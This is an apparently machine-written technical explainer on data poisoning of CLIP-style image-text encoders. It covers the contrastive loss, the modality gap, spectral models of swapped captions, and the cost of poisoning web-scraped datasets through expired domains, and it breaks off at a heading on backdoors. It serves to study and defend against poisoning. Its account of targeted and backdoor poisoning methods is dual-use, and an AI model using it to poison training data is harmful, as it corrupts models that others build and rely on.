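# How data poisoning changes the structure of image-text embedding spaces

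## How image-text encoders group concepts, and how poisoned data gets in

Data poisoning means placing misleading examples in a model's training data to change what the model learns. Contrastive image-text encoders are vulnerable to it because they learn from very large collections of captioned pictures taken from the web without human review. Such an encoder has an image part and a text part, and training adjusts the two together until a picture and its caption get similar vectors. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the standard example, OpenAI's CLIP, on 400 million image-caption pairs from the public internet. Other systems reuse CLIP's vectors to classify, search, filter or generate pictures.

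An embedding is the vector that an encoder assigns to an image or a text. In a sound encoder, the embeddings of dog photographs lie near one another and some way from those of lorries. A cluster is the set of all embeddings that belong to one concept, according to labels the examiner fixes before measuring anything. Poisoned pairs, which are image-caption pairs that somebody has added to the training data to change the result, can disturb these clusters. Understanding how they do so requires knowing why clusters form, since the training procedure doesn't directly require them.

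### The contrastive loss

CLIP's image encoder is a standard vision network (a ResNet or a Vision Transformer), and its text encoder is a Transformer. Each ends in a linear map into a shared space. The model then divides every vector by its length, so all embeddings have length one and differ only in direction. The natural measure of similarity is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors of length one, this equals their dot product $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}$. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

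For unit-length vectors, cosine and straight-line distance carry the same information, since the squared distance between two vectors is $2(1-\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y})$. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) mistakenly gives this expression as the Euclidean distance itself, so a reader who compares figures across papers should check whether each figure is the distance or its square.

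During training the model takes a batch of $N$ pairs and computes all $N \times N$ cosines between the images and the captions. The loss is low when each image is more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and each caption more similar to its own image than to the other images. Write $\mathbf{x}_i$ for the embedding of the $i$-th image, $\mathbf{y}_j$ for that of the $j$-th caption and $s_{ij}$ for the cosine between them. The model turns each row of cosines into probabilities $p_{ij}$ over the captions, and each column into probabilities $q_{ij}$ over the images:

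$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}, \qquad q_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{kj}/\tau}}.$$

The image-to-text half of the loss is the average of $-\ln p_{ii}$ over the batch, the text-to-image half is the average of $-\ln q_{ii}$, and the contrastive loss is the mean of the two halves. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly a small difference in cosine affects the loss.

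A batch of three pairs is enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose the encoders produce these cosines (invented for the example):

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a cat on a sofa" | "a lorry on a road" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog photograph | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| cat photograph | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| lorry photograph | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

With $\tau = 0.01$, dividing the first row by $\tau$ gives 30, 28 and 20, which exponentiating and normalising turn into probabilities of 0.881, 0.119 and 0.00004. The dog photograph therefore contributes $-\ln 0.881 = 0.127$ to the loss. The cat photograph gets its own caption with probability 0.982 and contributes 0.018, and the lorry photograph gets its own with probability 0.9999 and contributes 0.0001. The image-to-text half of the loss is the average of these three contributions, 0.048. The same calculation down the columns gives the correct pairs probabilities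 of 0.953, 0.953 and 0.9998, and the text-to-image half is 0.032. The loss for the batch is the average of the two halves, 0.040. An encoder that assigned the same cosine to every combination would have a loss of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$.

At a temperature of $\tau = 0.07$, the same cosines give the dog photograph's own caption a probability of only 0.50. Radford and colleagues started CLIP's temperature at 0.07 and let training adjust it, with a floor of 0.01 because lower values made training unstable. Liang and colleagues report a final value of 0.01, so training drove the temperature down to the floor.

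Differentiating the dog photograph's term shows where training moves its embedding. Apart from a correction that keeps the length at one, the direction is

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\Big[(1-p_{\text{own}})\,\mathbf{y}_{\text{own}} - \sum_{j \neq \text{own}} p_j\,\mathbf{y}_j\Big],$$

where the $p$ are the probabilities just computed. The embedding moves towards its own caption with weight 0.119 and away from the cat caption with almost exactly the same weight, while the lorry caption has practically no effect. Training thus spends most of its effort on the captions that an image could plausibly take, and this is why relations between neighbouring concepts are the delicate part of the space. CLIP's real batches held 32,768 pairs, so a photograph usually had many near rivals.

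### Why similar captions make a cluster

Suppose a later batch contains another dog photograph, with the caption "a dog in the snow". The text encoder gives the two dog captions similar embeddings, since they share words and describe similar pictures. If their cosine is 0.9 and each has a cosine of 0.5 with the lorry caption, the distance formula puts the dog captions 0.45 apart and each of them 1.0 from the lorry caption. Training therefore moves the embeddings of the two dog photographs towards nearly the same point and away from nearly the same non-matching captions. After many batches, they end up close together.

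The loss never compares one image with another, so images form clusters only through their captions. Likewise, captions cluster because they accompany similar images. When captions are misleading, as in mismatched pairs, the same process groups the wrong images together.

Training also pushes similar pairs apart. If both dog pairs fall in one batch, the formula counts the snow caption as a wrong answer for the beach photograph, even though the caption also describes a dog. This keeps the members of a cluster from collapsing onto a single point, so even a clean encoder's clusters have some width.

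Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, give direct evidence that such clusters follow meaning. They compared pairs of photographs from ImageNet, a labelled collection with 1,000 classes, and found that the more similar two photographs' embeddings were, the more likely the photographs were to share a label. Clusters match labels only loosely, however, because web captions are imprecise. Carlini and Terzis mention a caption that contains the word "basketball" but describes a hoop on the side of a house. Anyone sorting images by label should therefore expect some to fall outside their label's cluster, whether or not the encoder has been poisoned.

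### The modality gap

Image embeddings and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space, so even a dog photograph and its caption lie apart. Researchers call this separation the modality gap. Liang and colleagues measured it as $\lVert \bar{\mathbf{x}} - \bar{\mathbf{y}} \rVert$, the distance between the mean image embedding $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ and the mean text embedding $\bar{\mathbf{y}}$. They got 0.82 for CLIP on 5,000 captioned photographs, where the maximum possible distance between two points is 2. They found the same separation in models for video, medical images and amino-acid sequences. CLIP-style models still often have it, according to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026).

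Liang and colleagues partly explain the gap between image and text embeddings by the state of the networks before training. A deep network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In an untrained ResNet, the average cosine between the embeddings of two inputs was 0.99. They initialised a network 25 times and got 25 distinct cones, so two encoders start with their embeddings apart. Training then keeps them some distance apart, depending on the temperature.

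Other researchers doubt that this fully explains the gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) simulated an ideal case without the causes proposed in earlier work, and a gap still remained at the end of training. The paper attributes the gap to contrastive training itself and prefers the term "contrastive gap". *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes from the literature, including too little training, an imbalance of information between images and captions, and mismatched pairs.

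Mismatched pairs are one possible cause of the modality gap, but several others are harmless, so a changed gap alone is weak evidence that an encoder was poisoned. A small gap is not a sign of a healthy encoder either. Liang and colleagues improved CLIP's results on several tasks by widening the gap, and *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* reviews two studies that found that narrowing it after training can make results worse.

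Because of the gap, image clusters and text clusters need to be examined separately. Liang and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.47 between the embeddings that CLIP's Vision Transformer gives to varied photographs. In a model with that average, and with image-caption cosines like those in the worked batch, a dog photograph lies nearer to a typical photograph of anything than to its own caption. A clustering algorithm run on the pooled embeddings would mainly separate images from texts, and only secondarily separate concepts. Shifting all the texts together relative to the images would also change every image-text distance while leaving the clusters within each type intact.

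Carlini and Terzis point out that training can fit a mismatched image-caption pair from poisoned data by moving the image embedding, the caption embedding, or both a little. As a result, the damage may be mostly in one encoder and almost invisible in the other.

Baseline similarity also differs between models. Carlini and Terzis found that unrelated natural images in their CLIP-style model typically had a cosine of about 0.1, far below the 0.47 that Liang and colleagues measured in OpenAI's. A cosine of 0.4 between images of a dog and a lorry would be normal in OpenAI's model but suspiciously high in Carlini and Terzis's, so it makes little sense to apply one paper's threshold to another paper's model.

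### Zero-shot classification and the linear probe

Zero-shot classification is one of two common ways to get a classifier from such an encoder. The user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder embeds it. The classifier then labels an image with the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding. This method needs no labelled images. Radford and colleagues used it to reach 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as the original ResNet-50, which had trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images.

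Zero-shot classification works across the modality gap because it depends on which class text is nearest to the image, however far away all the texts are. If every text embedding carries a common offset $\mathbf{c}$, the image's similarity to class $k$ becomes $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}_k + \mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{c}$. The second term is the same for all classes, so it doesn't change their order before any rescaling to length one.

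Zero-shot classification accuracy also depends on how the class names are worded. A bare class name can be ambiguous (a crane is a bird or a machine). Radford and colleagues raised accuracy by almost 5 points on average across 36 datasets by putting class names into descriptive phrases and combining several phrases per class. Two encoders' scores are comparable only if the tester uses the same phrases for both.

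A linear probe tests the image encoder without using the text encoder. The tester freezes the image encoder, embeds a set of labelled images and trains a linear classifier, which separates classes with flat boundaries, on the embeddings. Carlini and Terzis used 50,000 random ImageNet training images for their probe. Because the probe fits its boundaries to the image clusters wherever they are, it can succeed even when clusters have moved away from their class texts, provided they remain separable. A fault in the text encoder alone will harm zero-shot classification but not affect the probe. Using both methods therefore gives more information about where the damage is than using either alone.

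### Kinds of poisoning

Targeted poisoning aims to change the result for particular inputs or one class, such as making a classifier label one chosen photograph as a basketball. A backdoor is a learned rule that sends any input containing a chosen mark, called the trigger, towards a chosen target. Availability poisoning aims to make the whole model less useful.

Two ratios measure the amount of poison, and they can differ by a factor of many thousands. The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned pairs as a share of the whole training set. The concept share is the number of poisoned pairs about a concept as a share of all training pairs about that concept. Radford and colleagues assembled CLIP's training set from 500,000 search queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. A thousand poisoned pairs collected for one query would be 0.00025% of such a set but at least 5% of that query's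 pairs. The concept share could be lower, since other queries also bring in pictures of the concept.

### Why web-scraped data was exposed, and what has changed

For reasons of storage, privacy and copyright, the maintainers of many public image-text datasets publish only a list of web addresses with captions. Each user downloads the images later, and the image at an address can change in the meantime. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied one way this can happen, in which a domain's registration lapses and someone else buys it. The new owner can then replace the images while the old captions stay in the list, which creates mismatched pairs.

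Researchers checked the domains behind ten datasets in 2022. Expired domains hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of 408 million image-text pairs, and 6.48% of those in PubFig, a much older collection of faces. Control of at least 0.01% of each dataset would have cost less than 60 dollars a year at 2023 prices. The researchers bought a few such domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that a hostile owner could have poisoned.

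To test whether control over images alone would be enough, they altered a local copy of LAION-400M and trained one model on it with OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. For each of ten ImageNet classes, they replaced 1,000 images whose captions named the class with a single unrelated picture. The trained model's zero-shot classifier assigned six of the ten pictures to their intended classes. In a similar experiment, they tried to make a safety filter flag ten harmless pictures as obscene and succeeded with nine.

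The paper gives two different figures for the share of poisoned data. A thousand images out of 408 million is 0.000245%, which agrees with the 0.00025% in the main text, while the appendix's 0.000025% is ten times too low. Both figures refer to one target. The same training run held ten sets of 1,000 for the classes and ten more for the filter, so its total poisoning rate was about 0.005% if the sets did not coincide. Carlini and colleagues do not give the concept shares, which would help to explain why six targets succeeded and four failed. The experiment establishes that such poisoning can work at web scale, but ten targets are too few to show how often it does. Even if the targets were independent, which they were not within a single model, six successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 26% and 88%.

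Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that anyone had already done this. They searched Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million image-text pairs, by visual similarity and found one suspicious domain, whose new owner was only serving advertisements. They found no case in LAION-400M. About 180 million of its images had changed since release, but in the thousands of domains they sampled, the changes appeared to have ordinary causes.

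The study describes the situation in 2022 and 2023, and some maintainers have acted since. Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all, so that users can discard any download that doesn't match. Maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, added hashes. LAION (2024), in *Releasing Re-LAION-5B*, confirms that it computed hashes for its larger LAION-5B collection in March 2023 in response to the study. It later used them to find and remove links to suspected child abuse material. The cleaned collection of 5.5 billion pairs is still a list of links.

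Hashes can catch replaced images only if a dataset includes them and the download program checks them. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the study had no hashes. Carlini and colleagues added a checking option to img2dataset, the usual download program, which accounted for about three quarters of the requests they logged. PyPI's *img2dataset* page lists that option as off by default. Users have a reason to leave it off, because a strict check rejects resized images as well as replaced ones. Of the 3.3 million original images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million.

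A matching hash shows only that an image is the same one the maintainer hashed. A pair still passes the check if it was already misleading when the maintainer collected it, or if somebody swapped the image before the maintainer downloaded it for hashing.

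## Why mismatched captions pull clusters together

The contrastive loss does not distinguish misleading pairs from correct ones, so training pulls each image's embedding toward the embedding of whatever caption came with it. The worse the caption fits, the stronger the pull.

### The gradient of one poisoned pair

Suppose the dog photograph from the worked batch is paired with the lorry caption, while the dog caption belongs to another picture in the batch. At a temperature of 0.01, the encoder still gives the lorry caption a probability of 0.00004, but the loss now treats that caption as correct. The photograph's contribution to the loss rises from 0.127 to 10.1. Its embedding moves towards the lorry caption with a weight of almost exactly 1, about eight times the weight of 0.119 that pulled it towards its own caption in the clean batch. It also moves away from the dog caption with a weight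 of 0.881. The text-to-image half of the loss moves the lorry caption towards the dog photograph and away from any photographs of lorries in the batch.

Training changes the encoder's weights, which all inputs share. A step that moves the embedding of a dog photograph towards its mismatched lorry caption therefore also moves the embeddings of other images that the encoder processes in a similar way. If the other dog photographs move in the same direction, the whole dog cluster drifts towards the lorry captions.

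Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, argue that poisoned pairs mostly have little effect on the model early in training. Clean pairs of one category resemble each other, so their gradients point in similar directions and add up to a large push. A poisoned pair resembles neither the clean pairs of its image's category nor those of its caption's, so their gradients don't reinforce its own. For example, a hundred gradients of length one sum to a vector of length 71 if each has a cosine of 0.5 with every other, but only 10 if they are all perpendicular. Yang and colleagues observed that the similarity between image and caption rose quickly for clean pairs and more slowly for poisoned ones, and they based a training defence on this difference.

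The argument has two weak points. First, poisoned pairs can align with each other even if they don't align with clean ones. In a targeted attack they usually will, because they all share one image and their captions all describe one class. Second, the advantage of the clean pairs fades during training. An untrained encoder gives all captions similar cosines, so every pair starts with about the same weight, and alignment determines what the model learns first. Once the model fits the clean pairs, their weights shrink, while a poisoned pair it hasn't yet fit keeps a weight near 1.

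*Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2024), a later paper by the same researchers, reports that the lag can be as short as a single pass through the data, after which a poisoning rate of 0.01% was enough to make poisoned pairs indistinguishable from clean ones. The gradient argument therefore explains the order in which an encoder learns, but finding where the clusters end up requires looking at the minimum of the loss.

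### Two concepts with swapped captions

The minimum is easiest to calculate for a close relative of CLIP's loss. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, introduced it for training on images alone, where it performed about as well as the standard losses. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2023), in *On the Generalization of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, extended it to image-caption pairs. With $f(x)$ for the embedding of image $x$ and $g(y)$ for that of caption $y$, the loss is

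$$-2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[f(x)\cdot g(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{independent}}\big[(f(x)\cdot g(y))^2\big].$$

The first average runs over the training pairs and rewards a high score for each. The second runs over images and captions drawn independently, and penalises scores far from zero. CLIP's loss uses the logarithm of a sum of exponentials instead of the second average. The embeddings here can have any length.

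Let $P(x,y)$ be the probability that a training pair consists of image $x$ and caption $y$, and $P(x)$ and $P(y)$ the separate probabilities of each. The score $s = f(x)\cdot g(y)$ contributes $-2P(x,y)\,s + P(x)P(y)\,s^2$ to the loss, which is lowest at

$$s = \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)}.$$

The ideal score for an image and a caption is how often they occur together divided by how often they would by chance. An encoder can reach the ideal score for every pair at once if its embeddings have enough dimensions.

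Suppose that the data contain equal numbers of dog and lorry pairs, and that a fraction $e$ of each concept's photographs has a caption from the other concept. Suppose also that within each concept, all photographs are interchangeable, and so are all captions. A random pair then contains a dog photograph and a dog caption with probability $(1-e)/2$, and a dog photograph and a lorry caption with probability $e/2$. The ideal scores are $2(1-e)$ for a right caption and $2e$ for a wrong one.

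Zhang and colleagues show that minimising this loss amounts to approximating a normalised co-occurrence matrix, whose entries are $P(x,y)/\sqrt{P(x)P(y)}$. For dogs and lorries it is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1-e & e \\ e & 1-e \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $M$ by $(1,1)$ gives $(1,1)$ back, and multiplying it by $(1,-1)$ gives $(1-2e)$ times $(1,-1)$. As long as $e$ is at most one half, the factors 1 and $1-2e$ are the singular values of $M$, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its main directions. The direction $(1,1)$ gives dogs and lorries the same value, and $(1,-1)$ gives them opposite values, which distinguishes them. Swapping captions weakens only the second direction.

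The embeddings follow from the singular values. If the image encoder and the text encoder each take the square root of every singular value, dog photographs and dog captions lie at $(1, \sqrt{1-2e})$, and lorry photographs and lorry captions at $(1, -\sqrt{1-2e})$. The dot product of a dog and a lorry is $1-(1-2e) = 2e$. That of a dog with itself is $1+(1-2e) = 2(1-e)$. These match the ideal scores, and the cosine between the two image clusters is their ratio:

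$$\cos(\text{dogs}, \text{lorries}) = \frac{2e}{2(1-e)} = \frac{e}{1-e}.$$

| Share of swapped captions, $e$ | Second singular value | Cosine between image clusters | Ideal softmax score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

(The last column belongs to CLIP's own loss, discussed below.)

In this model the clusters move closer together long before classification fails. A dog photograph has a cosine similarity of 1 with dog captions and $e/(1-e)$ with lorry captions, so for every $e$ below one half, zero-shot classification stays correct and a linear probe can still separate the clusters. At one half, the captions carry no information about the images and the clusters coincide.

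The dog and lorry clusters can merge sooner if the data contain more distinctions than the embeddings have dimensions. According to Zhang and colleagues, an encoder with $k$-dimensional embeddings can keep only the $k$ largest singular values. The encoder therefore drops the weakest distinctions, and swapping captions between dogs and lorries makes it more likely to drop the one between them.

The cosine $e/(1-e)$ depends on the square-root split, which the loss does not require. Zhang and colleagues show that one encoder can take a larger share of each singular value if the other takes correspondingly less. At $e = 0.1$, the image clusters could stay perpendicular while the caption clusters reached a cosine of 0.22, with the same loss. This corresponds to Carlini and Terzis's remark that a mismatched pair can move either embedding or both. An equal penalty on the length of both kinds of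 embedding would select the square-root split. In HaoChen and colleagues' original version, the split cannot vary because a single encoder produces both embeddings.

### Captions as bridges between images

Images cluster only through their captions. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best image embeddings are the same, up to scaling and rotation, as those from a loss that compares images directly and counts two images as a match when they share a caption. A lorry caption on a dog photograph therefore links it to every lorry photograph with that caption. In the two-concept model, if a fraction $e$ of captions are wrong, two images drawn for the same caption show different concepts with probability $2e(1-e)$. When 10% of captions are wrong, this probability is 18%, nearly double the caption error rate, because either image may be the mismatched one.

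The effect of mismatched captions depends on which concepts they come from as well as how many there are. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common concepts, and 10% of each concept's captions are wrong and drawn evenly from the other 999. Given enough dimensions, the same calculation puts the cosine between any two image clusters at about 0.0001. If two concepts instead swap 10% of their captions with each other, the cosine between their image clusters is 0.11. Ordinary noise in web captions is mostly scattered, though similar concepts such as dogs and wolves are confused more often than dissimilar ones. An attacker can concentrate the wrong captions on a chosen pair of concepts.

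Nakada, Gulluk and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion about random mismatches with a different method in *Understanding Multimodal Contrastive Learning and Incorporating Unpaired Data*. They study linear encoders and show that each training step moves them along the leading singular vectors of a matrix of image-caption correlations. For a simplified version of the loss, they prove that the encoders recover the true directions, given enough data, as long as some fixed share of the pairs is correct. Their error bound is inversely proportional to that share, so if the share is halved, keeping the same bound requires four times as much data.

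They also ran a small experiment with ten classes, matching 500 handwritten digits to 500 pictures of clothing. They deleted each correct match with probability $p'$ and created each false one with the same probability. Accuracy in finding a matching partner was 0.684 at $p' = 0.1$, 0.628 at 0.2 and 0.159 at 0.3. There were nine times as many possible false matches as true ones, so by simple counting, about 50%, 69% and 79% of the resulting pairs were wrong. The encoders therefore still worked when most pairs were random mismatches, but failed rather suddenly as the share of mismatches rose further. The theorem's smooth bound doesn't predict this sudden failure.

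### One-way poisoning

An attacker has no need to swap captions in both directions. Suppose each concept has $n$ clean pairs, and somebody adds $dn$ pairs of dog photographs with lorry captions. There are now $(1+d)n$ pairs with dog photographs and as many with lorry captions, but still $n$ with lorry photographs and $n$ with dog captions. Each entry of the normalised matrix is a count divided by the square root of its row total times its column total:

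$$M = \begin{pmatrix} \dfrac{1}{\sqrt{1+d}} & \dfrac{d}{1+d} \\[2ex] 0 & \dfrac{1}{\sqrt{1+d}} \end{pmatrix}.$$

The largest singular value of such a matrix is always 1, and the product of its two singular values equals the determinant, so the second singular value is the determinant itself, $1/(1+d)$. Poisoned pairs make up a share $d/(1+d)$ of all pairs with dog photographs, so the second singular value is one minus that share.

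One-way poisoning merges the concepts less completely. With the even split between encoders, the cosine between the image clusters is $d/\sqrt{2(d^2+2d+2)}$, which is 0.05 for $d=0.1$ and 0.32 for $d=1$. It never exceeds 0.71, however many pairs the attacker adds, because the lorry photographs keep their own captions.

Classification holds up even better. A dog photograph's ideal score for a dog caption is $(1+d)/d$ times its score for a lorry caption, and this ratio stays above 1 for any $d$. At $d=3$, three quarters of the dog photographs carry lorry captions, but the ideal encoder still scores the dog caption higher because the ideal score is divided by how common a caption is, and the attack has made lorry captions common.

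### The same data under CLIP's loss

CLIP applies a softmax loss, known as InfoNCE, in both directions. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) derives the loss's ideal solution, in which the probability that a candidate is the query's true partner is proportional to the candidate's probability given the query, divided by its overall probability. For any number of candidates, the exponential of the ideal score is therefore proportional to $P(x,y)/(P(x)P(y))$, the same ratio that the spectral loss recovers directly.

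For a dog photograph in the two-way model, the ratio is $2(1-e)$ for a dog caption and $2e$ for a lorry caption. The gap between the two ideal scores is

$$\ln\big(2(1-e)\big) - \ln(2e) = \ln\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

InfoNCE determines only the gap between two captions' scores for the same image, not the scores themselves. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) stresses that InfoNCE fixes the density ratio only up to a constant factor. The ideal score in a proof from *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) includes an extra term that depends on only one of the two inputs, and this term cancels when two captions are compared for the same image.

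Going from clean data to $e = 0.01$ moves the spectral model's image clusters by a cosine of only 0.01, whereas under the softmax loss the ideal gap falls from infinity to 4.6. On perfectly clean data, softmax training keeps widening the gap until the fixed length of the embeddings and the floor on the temperature stop it. CLIP's score is the cosine divided by the temperature, so at a temperature of 0.01, a gap of 4.6 requires a difference in cosine of just 0.046.

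Such small differences leave the position of the image clusters almost open. Write $\mathbf{x}_D, \mathbf{x}_L$ for the dog and lorry images and $\mathbf{y}_D, \mathbf{y}_L$ for their captions. Adding the conditions for the two kinds of photograph gives

$$(\mathbf{x}_D-\mathbf{x}_L)\cdot(\mathbf{y}_D-\mathbf{y}_L) = 2\tau\ln\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

If the image clusters are as far apart as the caption clusters, their cosine can be at most $1-\tau\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$. For $e = 0.01$ this limit is 0.954, while the spectral model gives a cosine of 0.01. Both figures describe encoders that fit the data perfectly. The formula $e/(1-e)$ therefore shows that the cosine rises with $e$ and the shape of that rise, but it doesn't predict the cosines of a real CLIP model. Real models also have the baseline similarity described earlier, while the two-concept model starts at zero.

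The link between mismatched captions and merging clusters extends beyond the spectral loss. *Contrastive Learning Is Spectral Clustering On Similarity Graph* (2023) shows that CLIP's training is equivalent to a generalised form of spectral clustering, a method that groups the points of a network by their connections. Here the network joins images to their captions, so a mismatched pair adds a connection between groups, as in the two-concept model.

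### Where real training departs from the model

These derivations depend mainly on the assumption that all dog photographs are interchangeable. In a real dataset, nearly every image appears once, with its own caption. If each image and caption is treated as distinct, the co-occurrence matrix has a single nonzero entry in each row and column, all its singular values are 1, and it contains no clusters. HaoChen and colleagues make the same point about images alone, and base their theory on the whole population of possible images, which includes many similar ones. The clusters in a trained encoder come from the network's tendency to treat similar inputs alike. The two-concept model assumes this tendency is perfect within a concept and absent between concepts.

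A network can also learn exceptions. In *Captured by Captions*, Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) measured how far CLIP-style models memorise individual image-caption pairs. Their score compares how well an image and its caption match in a model trained on the pair and in a model trained without it. They trained on COCO, a set of photographs with human-written captions, and gave 500 of 5,000 test pairs imprecise or incorrect captions. The miscaptioned pairs had an average memorisation score of 0.586, against 0.440 for the clean pairs trained alongside them. Without any miscaptioned pairs in training, the clean pairs scored 0.438.

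A model that memorises a wrong caption for one photograph can fit that pair while moving the other photographs' embeddings less, so real clusters may shift less than the two-concept model predicts. The evidence is indirect, because an unchanged memorisation score for clean pairs doesn't prove that their embeddings stayed in place. Training also repeated the data 100 times, which encourages memorisation. Wang and colleagues found more memorisation in the text encoder than in the image encoder, which is another reason to examine the two separately.

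Real concepts, such as dogs and wolves, also share captions before any poisoning, so $e$ starts above zero for these pairs. This matters because $e/(1-e)$ grows faster as $e$ increases. Swapping another five percent of all captions raises the cosine by 0.05 if the data were clean, and by almost 0.10 if a quarter of the captions were already wrong.

### Concept share and poisoning rate

The size of the dataset appears nowhere in the matrix $M$. Each entry divides a count by the totals of its own row and column, so the total number of pairs cancels. For one-way poisoning of two concepts of any size, the second singular value is

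$$\sqrt{(1-s_{\text{dog}})(1-s_{\text{lorry}})},$$

where $s_{\text{dog}}$ is the poisoned share of the pairs with dog photographs and $s_{\text{lorry}}$ that of the pairs with lorry captions. These are the concept shares of the two concepts, and the poisoning rate has no separate effect. A hundred million additional pictures of buildings would lower the rate and leave the damage to dogs as it was. More data of the same mixture would help, since it would also bring in clean dogs and lorries.

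Take a hundred poisoned pairs in a training set of 400 million, the size of CLIP's. The poisoning rate is 0.000025%. If the concept has 10,000 pairs, poisoned ones included, the concept share is 1%. With an equally common target concept, the second singular value falls to 0.99 and the image clusters reach a cosine of 0.005, which is hardly a merger. In a concept with only 400 pairs, the same hundred make up 25%. Against an equally rare target the singular value is 0.75 and the cosine 0.14. The poisoning rate is identical in the two cases. (The pair counts are illustrative; real ones vary enormously between concepts.)

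Poisoning rates are therefore hard to compare across studies. Yang and colleagues, among others, quote 0.0001% as enough for a targeted attack. The figure comes from Carlini and Terzis's work on a dataset of three million image-text pairs, where it amounts to three pairs. In a dataset of 400 million, the same rate would be 400 pairs, and their effect would depend on the concept they were about.

Concept share depends on where the examiner draws the concept's boundary. A hundred poisoned pictures of one dog breed may be a large share of that breed's images but a negligible share of all dog images. The relevant boundary is the set of images that the encoder moves together, which nobody knows exactly before measuring it.

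### Why a single image is easier to move

The smallest possible concept is a single photograph. If it has no clean pairs in the training data, its poisoned share is 100% from the first poisoned pair on, the second singular value is zero, and the ideal encoder places it among the images of the target concept. HaoChen and colleagues describe this situation using conductance, the fraction of a group's connections that lead out of it. A good cluster has low conductance. A single image has a conductance of 1 because it is the only member of its group, so all its connections lead out.

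Even an image that has clean pairs has only a few, so poisoned pairs can outnumber them. Suppose a dog photograph appears once with a dog caption and a hundred times with lorry captions, and dogs and lorries have 10,000 clean captions each. The ideal score for a lorry caption is then 99 times that for a dog caption. If the same hundred lorry captions are instead spread over all the dog photographs, the ideal score for a dog caption is about 100 times that for a lorry caption. Dividing by how common a caption is protected the concept from one-way poisoning, but it doesn't protect a single image, because a hundred extra lorry captions among 10,000 barely change how common they are.

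In practice, similar images make a photograph somewhat harder to poison, because the encoder has to tell it apart from them. Yang and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that an image is harder to poison the closer it lies to its true cluster at the start of training. Encoders do still learn exceptions, as the memorised captions in Wang and colleagues' experiment show, and an exception for one photograph has very little effect on the other dog photographs. A backdoor exploits the same ability to learn exceptions, but uses a mark, called a trigger, instead of a single photograph. The trigger appears only in poisoned pairs, so no clean pair links it to a different caption.

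A successful attack of this kind may barely change the clusters. Since no two embeddings are more than 2 apart, moving one photograph out of a cluster of 10,000 shifts the cluster's mean by at most 0.0002.

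## What each kind of poisoned data does to the embeddings

Poisoning aimed at a single photograph leaves one point out of place. A backdoor adds a cluster that appears only when images carry the trigger. Pairing one class with another brings their clusters together, and poisoning a whole concept can also affect its neighbours. Poisoning a whole dataset can stop an encoder from grouping images by their content. Most of these distortions are local, so they can easily go unnoticed in an average over all embeddings.

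### A single photograph

Carlini and Terzis tested the smallest attack on Conceptual Captions, a dataset of three million image-text pairs. They randomly chose a photograph from the validation set and one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They then added between 1 and 512 pairs matching the photograph with captions about that class, and trained 32 CLIP-style models from scratch. With only three poisoned pairs, zero-shot classification gave the photograph the attacker's label 40% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a random guess. Because this estimate comes from only 32 models, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 25% to nearly 60%.

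Poisoning moved the photograph's embedding in these models. Carlini and Terzis found that a linear probe mislabelled the photograph exactly when zero-shot classification did. The probe doesn't use captions, so it would have stayed correct if training had fitted the poisoned pairs by moving the caption embeddings instead. The pairs all used the same image with different captions, so training could fit them all at once by moving one image embedding rather than many text embeddings.

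When the test was repeated on 15 million pairs from YFCC, a larger collection, 15 poisoned pairs succeeded 20% of the time. The poisoning rate was the same 0.0001% and there were five times as many poisoned pairs, but the attack succeeded half as often, so neither the rate nor the count predicts success across datasets.

Moving one photograph barely changes any cluster, so an examiner can find the damage only by checking images one at a time, for instance by comparing each photograph's neighbours with its neighbours in the clean reference.

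### A backdoor

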